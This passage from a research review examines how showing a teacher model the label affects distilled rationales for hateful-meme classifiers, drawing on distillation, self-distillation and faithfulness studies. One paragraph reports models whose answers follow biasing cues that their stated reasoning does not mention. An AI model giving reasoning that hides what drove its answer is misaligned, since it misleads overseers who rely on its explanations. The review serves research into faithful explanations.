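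The deletion result is surprising if backward reasoning itself is the problem, because the rest of each trace was still written with the answer in view. A simpler explanation is that the student learned to write a line it cannot get right without the answer. Such a line would be harder to remove from a meme rationale, because the same words can state both the verdict and the main reason, as in a rationale that begins "The caption mocks women drivers."

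### Seeing the answer or arguing towards it

Unlike the original answer-blind prompt, the original answer-conditioned prompt shows the answer and asks for an argument that reaches it. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | MATH-500 | Loss against answer-blind |
|---|---|---|
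| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution first and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Asking the teacher to derive the solution first removed almost three-quarters of the loss, and the answer-first rate of its traces fell from 47.4% to 36.0%. The neutral instructions removed nearly all of the loss. Their figures may slightly understate the remaining loss, because those students trained with a different memory setting, under which an answer-blind student scored 96.2 in one run. Measured against that score, the losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points, still small next to 16.2, so most of the loss came from asking the teacher to argue towards the answer.

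Meme prompts, including those in Mr.Harm and MemeXplain, usually make that request. MemeReason's instruction to reason independently is closer to the derive-first prompt. None of these studies compared different instructions while keeping the teacher and memes the same, although changing a sentence in the prompt takes very little work.

The derive-first prompt may work less well for memes. Lee and colleagues tested it on problems that the teacher could solve by itself, so it could write an actual derivation. A teacher that can't interpret a meme can only follow the instruction by making its justification look like a derivation.

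### Predicting the loss before training

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment with seven more reasoning models, each of which learned from its own traces. For each model they calculated how much the answer-first rate rises when the prompt includes the answer:

ΔAFR = AFR(answer-conditioned) − AFR(answer-blind)

This requires only a sample of traces and no training. The other columns in the table are MATH-500 scores.

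| Model | ΔAFR | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 |
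| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 |

The correlation between ΔAFR and the loss is 0.96, although with eight models the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Lee and colleagues predicted the loss for four of the models before testing the trained students, and their predictions were 0.2 to 5.4 points too low. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students broke down and solved under 5% of the problems.

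DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 79.6 to 82.4 when trained on answer-conditioned traces, but reached 89.7 when trained on answer-blind ones. Meme studies that compare a trained student only with its starting point could miss a similar shortfall, because they would see only the improvement. Answer-blind training can also hurt performance, and it lowered the score of the Llama-based DeepSeek model by 12 points.

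Hateful-meme classifiers usually learn from explanations written by a different model, and answer-conditioned traces can lower performance in that setting too. A Qwen3-8B student scored 14.8 points lower when trained on answer-conditioned traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B than on answer-blind traces from the same teacher. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the drop was 10.2 points. When Qwen3-8B was the teacher and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was the student, the average drop was 6.9 points, but the drops in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

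A similar measure for memes would need to locate the verdict in each rationale instead of a number. Researchers could show a classifier the rationale one sentence at a time and record when it can first predict the label. They could then compare several prompts before training any student.

### No loss on multiple-choice tests

Lee and colleagues also gave the two Qwen3-8B students questions from MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions.

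| Test | Before training | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2,000 questions) | 54.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 questions) | 41.9 | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The answer-conditioned student was 0.8 points behind on MMLU and 2.6 points ahead on GPQA-Diamond, where 2.6 points is about five questions. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that answer-conditioned training harms performance when a student has to derive an answer, but not when it selects an option.

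If that is right, the large losses in mathematics may be weak evidence about a classifier that chooses between "hateful" and "not hateful". But both students had trained only on mathematics traces, so the test shows only that bad mathematics traces did not make their multiple-choice answers worse. A closer parallel to memes would be a student trained on a teacher's justifications of given multiple-choice answers, which the test did not include.

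The scores are also low for a model that solves 95% of MATH-500. The students may have reasoned very little before choosing an option. If so, any damage to their reasoning would have had little effect on the scores.

Some earlier work trained models on justifications for multiple-choice answers, and its results support the boundary. Answer-conditioned rationales raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA in the STaR study and for Wadhwa and colleagues' student models, but neither study had the same teacher explain the same questions with and without the answer.

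*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews contrary evidence from an experiment in which a strong model taught a weaker one and the teacher's extra information was varied. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, the score was 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. So showing the answer is not guaranteed to be harmless, even in a multiple-choice format.

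### Where memes fall

Like the multiple-choice tests, meme classification has a small set of possible answers, in this case two. Students trained on labels alone can classify nearly 80% of Hateful Memes correctly without writing anything first, so an early verdict is usually right, whereas an early answer to an olympiad problem is usually a guess. Wadhwa and colleagues' students did better when they gave the answer first. Stating the answer early, which caused most of the damage in mathematics, could therefore be harmless or even useful in a classifier.

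Getting to the right label can still take several steps. To understand the parking meme, a student has to detect that the car is parked across two bays, identify the praise as sarcasm, and connect it to a stereotype about women drivers. Hateful Memes includes benign confounders so that students that skip such steps will get labels wrong. In mathematics, the loss was zero on the easiest competition problems and grew on harder ones, so an average over all memes could hide a loss on those that need the most inference.

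The drop that Saha and colleagues found on MuPHI, where a student has to infer the harm, is consistent with this result. However, they compared those rationales only with labels alone, so the drop may come from writing any rationale before the verdict.

The risk probably depends on whether the explanation or the label comes first. An explain-then-detect student has to produce an argument before it outputs a label, much like a student solving a mathematics problem, so Lee and colleagues' findings seem most relevant to it. They seem less relevant to MemeIntel, which outputs the label first, and to Mr.Harm and ProKDA, which classify without writing a rationale.

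Lee and colleagues recommend generating traces without the answer and discarding those that reach a wrong one. This works better for mathematics than for memes, because a model rarely guesses the right answer to a competition problem, but with only two labels many lucky guesses pass the filter, as they can in HARE. For memes, answer-blind rationales could therefore be a poor substitute for label-conditioned ones, even if label-conditioned ones do some harm.

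A direct test could have one teacher explain the same memes with and without the label, using only memes that it classifies correctly unaided. Two students would then be trained on each set of rationales, one that explains before giving its label and one that gives its label first. If the mathematics result carries over, letting the teacher see the label should harm the performance of the student that explains first more than that of the other.

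### Self-distillation: the teacher is a copy that sees the answer

Other researchers in 2026 showed the answer to a copy of the student itself. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a solution r from the problem x alone. A frozen copy of the same model then receives the problem, the student's text and some extra information y, such as the correct answer. The copy writes nothing. At each position in the student's text, it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the student learns to match those probabilities. A basic version of the loss is

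L = (1 / N) · Σ_n KL( π₀(· | x, y, r_<n) ‖ π_θ(· | x, r_<n) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the student's text, π₀ is the frozen copy, π_θ is the student, and KL measures how far apart their distributions are.

The student practises on its own text, so it doesn't have to imitate whole arguments written by a better-informed model. But the copy's probabilities still depend on y, which the student never has. Robert and Qader explain that a copy given the answer favours words that lead straight to it and discourages words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. The student may then stop checking alternatives that it still needs to check.

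They conclude that extra information helps only if the student could reconstruct it at test time. Their review covers mathematics, but the same rule would suggest giving a meme teacher a good description of the picture rather than the label, because the student can largely recover the description from the image.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue et al., 2026) compares several kinds of extra information using competition mathematics. The table shows the average change in accuracy for five models under two limits on the length of the student's training text.

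| What the copy sees | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The bare answer gave the worst results of the three, worse even than a solution to a different problem. But the harm doesn't seem to depend on the answer being correct. In a further test with two models, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9 when the copy saw correct answers and 40.8 to 42.2 when it saw wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 57.4 with correct answers and 56.9 to 58.9 with wrong ones. If the students had been learning to argue towards the given answer, wrong answers should have done more harm. Li and colleagues attribute the signal to everything in the copy's prompt, including its format, not just the information it contains.

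Wrong answers matter more when the teacher writes the solution itself. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a wrong one and counted how often the teacher's solution ended with that wrong answer. A teacher that normally sees the answer followed the wrong one about four to five times as often as a teacher with a learned prompt in place of the answer. Meme teachers also write their own rationales, so this test suits them better than Li and colleagues' setup. If a teacher defends a swapped label as readily as the true one, its rationales provide little evidence about the meme.

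Giving the teacher extra information can also help the student. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and handle customer requests. The teacher shared its weights with the student but also received information from a stronger model's successful attempts, such as the actions that model had taken. On trip planning, the best version of Qwen3-8B reached 44.1%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

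Penaloza and colleagues also counted outputs that openly mention the extra information, with words such as "hint" or "secret". The share of these outputs rose during training, when the model had access to that information, but did not rise when they tested the student without it. Leakage in the training text therefore does not necessarily reappear when the student is used. But a keyword count would miss subtler habits, including the early answers that Lee and colleagues found in their student's own solutions.

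## Telling the teacher to hide the answer

A teacher that has to see the answer can be told not to give it away. Mr.Harm instructs its teacher not to state the label explicitly, and MemeReason instructs GPT-4.1 to reason independently of the explanations it has been shown. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this kind of instruction on ordinary chat questions. With the instruction, the teacher's reasoning traces shared slightly fewer words with the answer but depended on it about as much as before, and on one measure slightly more.

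### Three ways to measure dependence on the answer

Call the question Q, the answer A and the trace R. The first measure is word overlap. In its basic form it is

A_lex = LCS(R, A) / |A|

where |A| is the length of the answer and LCS is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If an answer has ten words and the trace contains six of them in order, the overlap is 0.6. The final version of the paper also filters out words from the question, since any relevant trace will repeat some of those.

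The second measure, which Peng and colleagues call trajectory anchoring, looks at the process of writing. A scoring model reads the finished trace twice, once with the answer in view and once without it. At each position t, it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy H of those probabilities shows how unsure it is. The score is the average drop in entropy when the answer is visible:

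A_traj = (1 / |R|) · Σ_t [H(next token | Q, R_<t) − H(next token | Q, A, R_<t)]

Suppose a user asks where to spend a weekend in Portugal, and the answer recommends Porto. Halfway through, the trace reads "For food and wine, the better choice is". Without the answer, the scoring model gives "Lisbon" and "Porto" 50% each, which is an entropy of 1 bit. With the answer in view, it gives "Porto" 90%, and the entropy is

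−(0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

The gap at this position is 0.53 bits. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measure the gap only at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the trace. If the gaps there were 0.10, 0.20, 0.53, 0.12 and 0.05, the trace would score 0.20. The last two gaps are small because Porto already appears in the trace by then, so giving the scoring model the answer adds little information.

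The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, asks how far the finished trace makes the answer predictable. With ℓ(A | c) = (1 / |A|) · log₂ P(A | c), the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in context c, it is

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the answer costs 2 bits per token given the question alone and 1.9 bits once the scoring model has read the trace, the trace has removed 5% of the surprise and scores 0.05. A good trace should make its answer somewhat more predictable, so a score above zero isn't a fault in itself.

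### What the ban changed

Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a model write traces under each of four prompts. Qwen3-Max, a large model, produced each answer by writing several drafts, grading them and merging the best parts. There were no official labels, so the study measures how much the traces depend on the supplied answer, whether or not that answer is right.

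The plain prompt asks for a detailed explanation of the solution. The ban prompt adds an order, printed three times, not to state or hint at anything from the solution. The stronger ban also forbids any sign of having "peeked" and threatens that the model will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler". A fourth prompt, plan-first, is the researchers' own alternative.

The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the average for traces written without the answer and 50 is the median of the four prompts. Lower scores are better. The second and third measures used either Qwen3-4B-Thinking or Qwen3-8B as the scoring model.

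| Prompt | Overlap | Process, 4B | Process, 8B | Predictability, 4B | Predictability, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Ban | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Stronger ban | 40.5 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| Plan-first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 35.2 |

With the 4B model, the stronger ban lowered overlap by 1.4 points and raised the process score by 5.2. With the 8B model, it raised the process score by only 0.8. Predictability fell slightly with both. The evidence that a ban fails to remove the answer's influence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes the problem worse.

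In the unscaled process scores for the 4B model, the average gap was 0.023 for traces written without the answer, 0.315 under the plain prompt and 0.347 under the stronger ban. Showing the answer greatly increased the gap, and forbidding its use increased it by about another 10%. Peng and colleagues also compared the two sets of next-token probabilities directly using KL divergence, and by that measure the stronger ban increased the answer's influence by only 3%.

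The paper's February preprint made a stronger claim. It used a different process measure, based on how evenly uncertainty is spread over a trace, and reported that the bans raised both that score and predictability. When the researchers reran the analysis with a better baseline of traces written without the answer, the increase was "no longer robust". They also found that the old measure depended heavily on trace length, and they dropped it. Peng and colleagues' code page, *SSR* (2026), lists the old measure among the program's outputs. The abstract in the conference's listing of *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* still describes it, so anyone who cites that abstract may repeat a finding that the paper's appendix has withdrawn.

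### The white bear

Peng and colleagues explain the result with ironic process theory, an idea from psychology. People told not to think of a white bear can find the thought harder to avoid because, according to the theory, they have to keep checking for it, which keeps it active. A language model told not to reveal an answer might likewise have to keep representing the answer to avoid revealing it.

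The measurements show how predictable a finished trace is with and without the answer. They don't measure monitoring inside the model that wrote it, so they don't test the analogy. The final paper presents the analogy as a hypothesis with three predictions: under a ban, the model should pay more attention to the answer, the answer should be easier to detect in its internal activity, and altering that activity should change the trace more. Peng and colleagues left testing these predictions to future work.

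Two other studies have looked for the effect in language models. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. They compared prompts that requested the concept, prohibited it or left it out. A prohibited concept was much easier to detect than an absent one, but harder than a requested one. Average attention to the words naming the concept was also slightly lower when it was prohibited than when it was requested, although a few parts of the network showed the reverse.

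In Peng and colleagues' case, the answer is in the prompt with or without the ban, so a comparison with an absent concept doesn't fit. The comparison between prohibited and requested concepts is closer, and its overall result goes against the analogy. Even that comparison is inexact, because a plain prompt that shows an answer does not order the model to repeat it.

Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, give the idea more support. They found a rebound after instructions not to mention something, and it was stronger after longer distracting text or text on a related subject. They traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden words. However, their prompts forbid a single word or concept, whereas a teacher has to build an argument towards the answer it is hiding.

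There is also a duller explanation for the higher process score. In the Porto example, the gap shrinks once the trace names Porto. If a ban keeps the name out, the answer in the prompt goes on supplying information that the trace lacks, so the gap stays open:

| Position in trace | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace names Porto halfway | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
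| Trace never names Porto | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

These numbers are invented, but the mechanism works without any monitoring. It also fits the slight fall in predictability under the bans. If this explanation is right, the extra gap should appear mainly in the later parts of the traces, which the researchers could check by reporting the five points separately. It can't be the only influence on the score, because plan-first traces reveal even less about the answer and still have a smaller gap.

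### Writing a plan first

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, gives the teacher something to do instead of something to avoid. The teacher first writes a plan S and then a trace that follows it:

S ~ P(S | Q, A)

R ~ P(R | S, Q, A)

Each step of the plan has one of eight tags, such as planning, retrieval, inference or evaluation, and a short description of the operation without its result. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed and "calculate 0.5" is not. The trace then has one paragraph for each step. For the parking meme, a plan might be:

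1. Planning: work out what the caption seems to praise.
2. Inference: compare the praise with what the picture shows.
3. Branching: consider both an affectionate and an insulting reading.
4. Evaluation: check whether the joke depends on a belief about a group.

The model sees the answer in both stages, as the A in each formula shows, so plan-first is still label-conditioned generation. It lowered all three scores with both scoring models. Its traces were only about 23 tokens shorter than those from the plain prompt, which is too little to explain the lower scores. The traces also stayed on topic. According to a language-model judge, 98.9% of them still pointed to the same kind of answer, compared with 99.6% for the plain prompt.

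But the plan-first traces still depended a good deal on the answer. Their unscaled process gap was 0.228, about ten times the figure for traces written without the answer. Peng and colleagues also swapped the visible answer for another, kept the question the same and regenerated the traces. Their score for change in wording was 0.812 under the plain prompt and 0.799 under plan-first. Some of that change would occur between any two samples, but the plan did little to reduce it. A comparison of content words showed a somewhat larger reduction, from 0.903 to 0.856.

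The comparison with the plain prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of the plan. The plan-first prompt is much longer and contains detailed advice about depth, caveats and building gradually to a conclusion. An otherwise identical prompt without a plan would show how much of the improvement comes from that advice.

### What students learned from the traces

For the training experiments, Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, wrote traces for 100,000 chat questions under each prompt. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned several students. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Arena-Hard tests open-ended requests, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and AIME 2025 has 30 competition math problems. For the last row, Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned the teacher to write plans and traces.

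| Training traces | Arena-Hard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Ban | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Stronger ban | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Plan-first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Plan-first, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Plan-first traces produced the best students. The bans had mixed effects. Compared with the plain prompt, the stronger ban raised all four student models' scores on Arena-Hard but lowered them on MultiChallenge. Qwen3-8B lost 5.2 points on MultiChallenge, or about 14 of the benchmark's 273 conversations. Traces with higher process scores were not generally worse for training, so the score can't replace testing the student.

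Part of the extra gain in the last row may come from imitating a stronger model, because that row's teacher was fine-tuned on plans and traces derived from Qwen3-Max's reasoning. But finishing the plan before starting the trace also seems to matter. When the researchers had the two written together, the Arena-Hard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 for the plain prompt.

The derive-first instruction that Lee and colleagues tried in mathematics clearly helped, even though it also holds back the answer. But it requires a derivation, whereas a ban alone doesn't specify what the teacher should write instead.

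### Two results on the same science test

Peng and colleagues compare a trained student with an untrained one when they report the fall on GPQA-Diamond from 58.1 to 49.5. Lee and colleagues use the same 198 multiple-choice questions and the same student model but compare two trained students, so their finding that showing the answer did no measurable harm does not necessarily contradict that fall.

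Training can lower the score even when the teacher never sees the answer. Lee and colleagues' answer-blind student also scored 4.3 points below the untrained model. Peng and colleagues trained for four epochs on 100,000 chat examples, few of them about science, whereas Lee and colleagues trained for one epoch on 935 mathematics problems. More training on less relevant material could easily explain why Peng and colleagues' student fell by 8.6 points, or 17 questions. The same may apply to AIME, where Peng and colleagues blame the lack of comparable mathematics in the training data.

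The study had no student trained on traces that Qwen3-235B wrote for the same questions without the answers, so it can't tell us what showing the answers contributed. The results suggest that the kind of answer-conditioned trace matters, since the plan-first student scored 3.7 points above the plain one on GPQA-Diamond. But every teacher in that comparison saw the answers, so the difference doesn't measure how much seeing them hurt.

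### What this means for meme prompts

The label may shape an entire rationale even if the word "hateful" never appears in it. Peng and colleagues' results make that likely for prompts such as Mr.Harm's, and are a good reason not to treat the absence of verdict words as evidence of independent reasoning. They do not show that Mr.Harm would have done better without its ban on those words. The ban may even have helped, because a student model learning to write rationales gains little from a verdict word it could copy into every example.

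The measures would need changing before being used on memes. Overlap means little when the answer is a single word. Predictability would be close to its maximum for any clear rationale. For example, if the scoring model initially gives "hateful" a probability of 50% and the rationale raises this to 99%, the score is about 0.99. A rationale written without seeing the answer would score just as high if it reached a firm conclusion.

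A less obvious problem is that the process score has little to measure when the answer is one of two labels. For an idealised model, the gaps over a whole trace add up, on average, to the information that the trace carries about the answer. A chat answer of several hundred words can contain a lot of information, but a choice between two labels contains at most one bit, so the average gap over a 100-token rationale could be no more than 0.01 bits. Most of that information would probably come from a few words, such as the first hint of mockery, and five sampled points would usually miss them.

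The gap can also be zero when the label reverses the scoring model's prediction. Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to an affectionate reading of the parking meme and 10% to an insulting one, and the label "hateful" swaps the two probabilities. The entropy stays the same. The KL divergence would detect the change because it compares the probabilities themselves.

Plans offer less protection for memes too. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much an n-step plan can reveal about the answer:

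I(A; S | Q, N = n) ≤ n · log₂ |F| + Σ_i ε_i

Here |F| is the number of tags, N is the number of steps, and ε_i limits what the description in step i reveals. With eight tags, each step's tag can carry up to 3 bits, so the tags in a six-step plan can carry up to 18. That is a tight limit for a long answer, but it doesn't stop the plan from revealing a binary label, which takes at most 1 bit. A teacher could reveal "hateful" by including a step such as "identify the stereotype", even though the step states no result. The bound also doesn't cover what leaks through the trace, because the teacher still sees the label when it writes the trace.

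A test on memes could have one teacher explain the same images under four conditions: without the label, with the label and a plain request, with the label and a ban on naming the verdict, and with the label and a plan. The researchers could score every token with "hateful", "not hateful" or no label in the prompt, keeping the image in view each time. They would also need to train a student on each set of rationales, because the dependence scores in Peng and colleagues' study did not reliably predict which students improved. With images, unlike chat questions, the ban might lead the teacher to describe the picture more closely or to invent a visual detail that implies the verdict, so people would have to check the descriptions against the memes.

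## Convincing explanations and explanations that drive the verdict

Reading a rationale may change how the person checking it sees the meme. Wang, Hee and colleagues measured this effect in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), using tweets and GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. The experiment is still useful because the researchers had GPT-3 generate justifications for the wrong label as well as the right one. MemeXplain's raters, by contrast, scored only explanations of labels they did not have to question.

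### How explanations changed readers' judgments

Wang and colleagues took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators vote on each label. All three had voted "hateful" for 25 of the tweets, none had voted "hateful" for another 25, and the other 50 had split votes. GPT-3 explained why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not, once after a plain request and once after a request to think step by step. Another prompt asked only for the tweet's context. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States, three for each tweet in each condition, to rate how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5.

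| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 |

A plain explanation for the wrong label moved the average rating by 0.48 points on non-hateful tweets and 0.39 on hateful ones. Without explanations, the two groups of tweets were 0.80 points apart. Non-hateful tweets shown with an explanation for "hateful" therefore had a slightly higher average rating than hateful tweets shown with an explanation for "not hateful".

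Step-by-step explanations for the wrong label had smaller effects, and neither was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had to invent convoluted arguments to defend a wrong label at length, and that readers noticed. A current model might defend wrong labels better.

Readers found the wrong explanations more persuasive than the correct ones when the tweets were not hateful. Plain explanations of why these tweets were hateful scored 3.37 out of 5 for persuasiveness, while the correct explanations scored 3.03. For hateful tweets, the correct explanations scored 3.60 and the wrong ones 2.33. GPT-3 seems to have been better at finding offence in a tweet than at explaining why there was none.

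The writer of one tweet told readers to ban the Nazis before worrying about the writer's own posts. Three people who saw no explanation rated the tweet 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's explanation for the label "hateful" was that the writer played down Nazi ideology, which is nearly the opposite of the tweet's meaning. The three people who read this explanation rated its persuasiveness at only 2.0, but two of them rated the tweet 4.

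Wang and colleagues report that the explanations could lead readers to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They count a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three readers who saw the explanation chose a different label from three other people who didn't. Two groups of three would disagree about some borderline tweets even if neither saw explanations, and the study didn't measure how often because it had only one group without them.

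When people saw both explanations, average ratings stayed within 0.15 points of those given with no explanation. The step-by-step pairs changed fewer labels than the plain pairs, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end.

### When the official label is wrong

GPT-3 defended wrong labels because the experiment required it. A label-conditioned teacher also defends the wrong label whenever a training meme is mislabeled. The student then learns both the label and an argument for it, and may repeat that argument for similar memes. A moderator who reads it sees the kind of one-sided explanation that shifted readers' ratings in Wang and colleagues' study.

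If the 15% disagreement that Kiela and colleagues found also holds for the training memes, about 1,300 of the 8,500 training rationales justify a label that a trained annotator would reject. Some of those disagreements must be close calls or mistakes by the new annotators, so the number of clear labeling errors is probably lower.

*Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021) describes a meme labeled "not hateful" that seems to disparage Catholics and priests. It also points out that similar memes about a running Black man have different labels.

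*VModA* (2025), which presents a system for moderating unsafe images, includes a manual check of 489 memes from the "unseen" part of Hateful Memes. The annotators judged 356 of the original labels (73%) to be wrong. That rate is far too high for the whole dataset, given Kiela and colleagues' result, so the 489 memes were probably not a random sample. But if they all came from the 2,000 memes in test unseen, the 356 would be 18% of that file even if every other label were correct. The original label was "not hateful" in 293 of the 356 cases, so the annotators may have used a broader definition of hate.

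A random sample would give a better estimate. For *Beyond Hate* (2026), experts added finer labels to 2,030 randomly chosen memes from the dataset. Comparing the new labels with the original ones could help, although the two sets of categories differ.

Researchers who use label-conditioned rationales could also have the teacher classify each meme before showing it the label, and have a person check the memes where the teacher's verdict differs from the label. With MemeReason's teacher, GPT-4.1, that would be about 2,200 training memes. The check would miss memes where the label is wrong and the teacher makes the same mistake.

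### Changing the rationale to see whether the verdict changes

Researchers can test whether a rationale affected the classifier's verdict by editing the rationale and asking the model for its verdict again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues did this with language models, editing their reasoning steps and checking whether the final answers changed.

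In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added a biasing cue to the prompt and found that it could change the model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues used cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary of their result in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (Menzat, Süss and colleagues, 2026), models trained with reinforcement learning were more faithful on other measures but often less likely to mention such cues. MemeReason and ExPO-HM both use reinforcement learning, so the same could be true of them.

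For a meme classifier, let v(x, r) be the verdict on meme x after rationale r, and let r′ be an edited rationale. Over N memes, the flip rate is

F = (1 / N) · Σ 1[v(x, r′) ≠ v(x, r)]

A low flip rate after a serious edit suggests that the student's verdict does not depend on its rationale, but a high one is harder to interpret. Suppose the student writes that the car stands across two bays, that the praise is therefore sarcastic, that the joke depends on a stereotype about women drivers, and finally that the meme is hateful. Three idealised students would respond to edits as follows.

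| Edit | Ignores the rationale | Copies the stated verdict | Uses the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the final statement that the meme is hateful | hateful | unsure | hateful |
| Change the first claim to "parked neatly", keep the rest | hateful | hateful | less sure |
| Replace with a rationale for "not hateful" | hateful | not hateful | not hateful |
| Replace with the sentence "This meme is not hateful" | hateful | not hateful | hateful |

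The most obvious test is to swap in a rationale for the other label, but this can't distinguish a student model that uses the reasons from one that copies the verdict. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical image models, similarly criticizes Lanham and colleagues' method because it doesn't control for a model deferring to the text it receives.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) ran a control for this. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about photographs with recoloured objects, with misleading cues in the picture and the text, and placed different passages before its answer. One passage was a clean rationale, which the model had written without the cues.

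| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Rationale written with the misleading cues | 3 |
| Clean rationale | 30 |
| The model's own cue-free answer, with no reasoning | 38 |
| Clean rationale with the answer removed | 1 |

Replacing the misled rationale with the clean one changed 37 of the 50 answers, apparently mostly because the clean rationale included an answer. The answer alone worked better than the whole rationale, and the rationale without its answer had almost no effect. Rahimiakbar and colleagues warn that the edited rationales contained mostly generic strategies, so a more informative argument might have helped. They ran the full set of controls on only one model and one task.

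Image models may also rely more on written reasoning than on visual reasoning. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines models whose reasoning mixes text with visual steps. Altering the text changed the models' predictions significantly, but altering the visual steps barely changed them. A meme classifier could likewise depend on its written rationale and make little use of the picture.

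Mei and colleagues use conditional decision entropy in ExPO-HM to measure how certain the model is of its decision after the original rationale. This is not an intervention test, because it doesn't change the rationale.

### What each output order allows

The meme systems discussed so far produce their verdicts in three ways, and each allows different tests.

| Output | Examples | Can the written explanation cause the verdict? | Useful test |
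|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Mr.Harm, ProKDA | No | Edit the meme and compare the verdict with a separately requested explanation |
| Verdict, then explanation | MemeIntel, HARE | No | Edit the meme or add a cue, and check what the explanation mentions |
| Explanation, then verdict | MemeReason, ExPO-HM | Yes | Cut, corrupt or replace the explanation |

When the system gives only a verdict, there is no explanation to test. Researchers can ask the same model for one in a separate prompt, but the model may use different information when it responds. The explanation could still be faithful if it names the features that determined the verdict, in which case editing those features in the meme should change the verdict.

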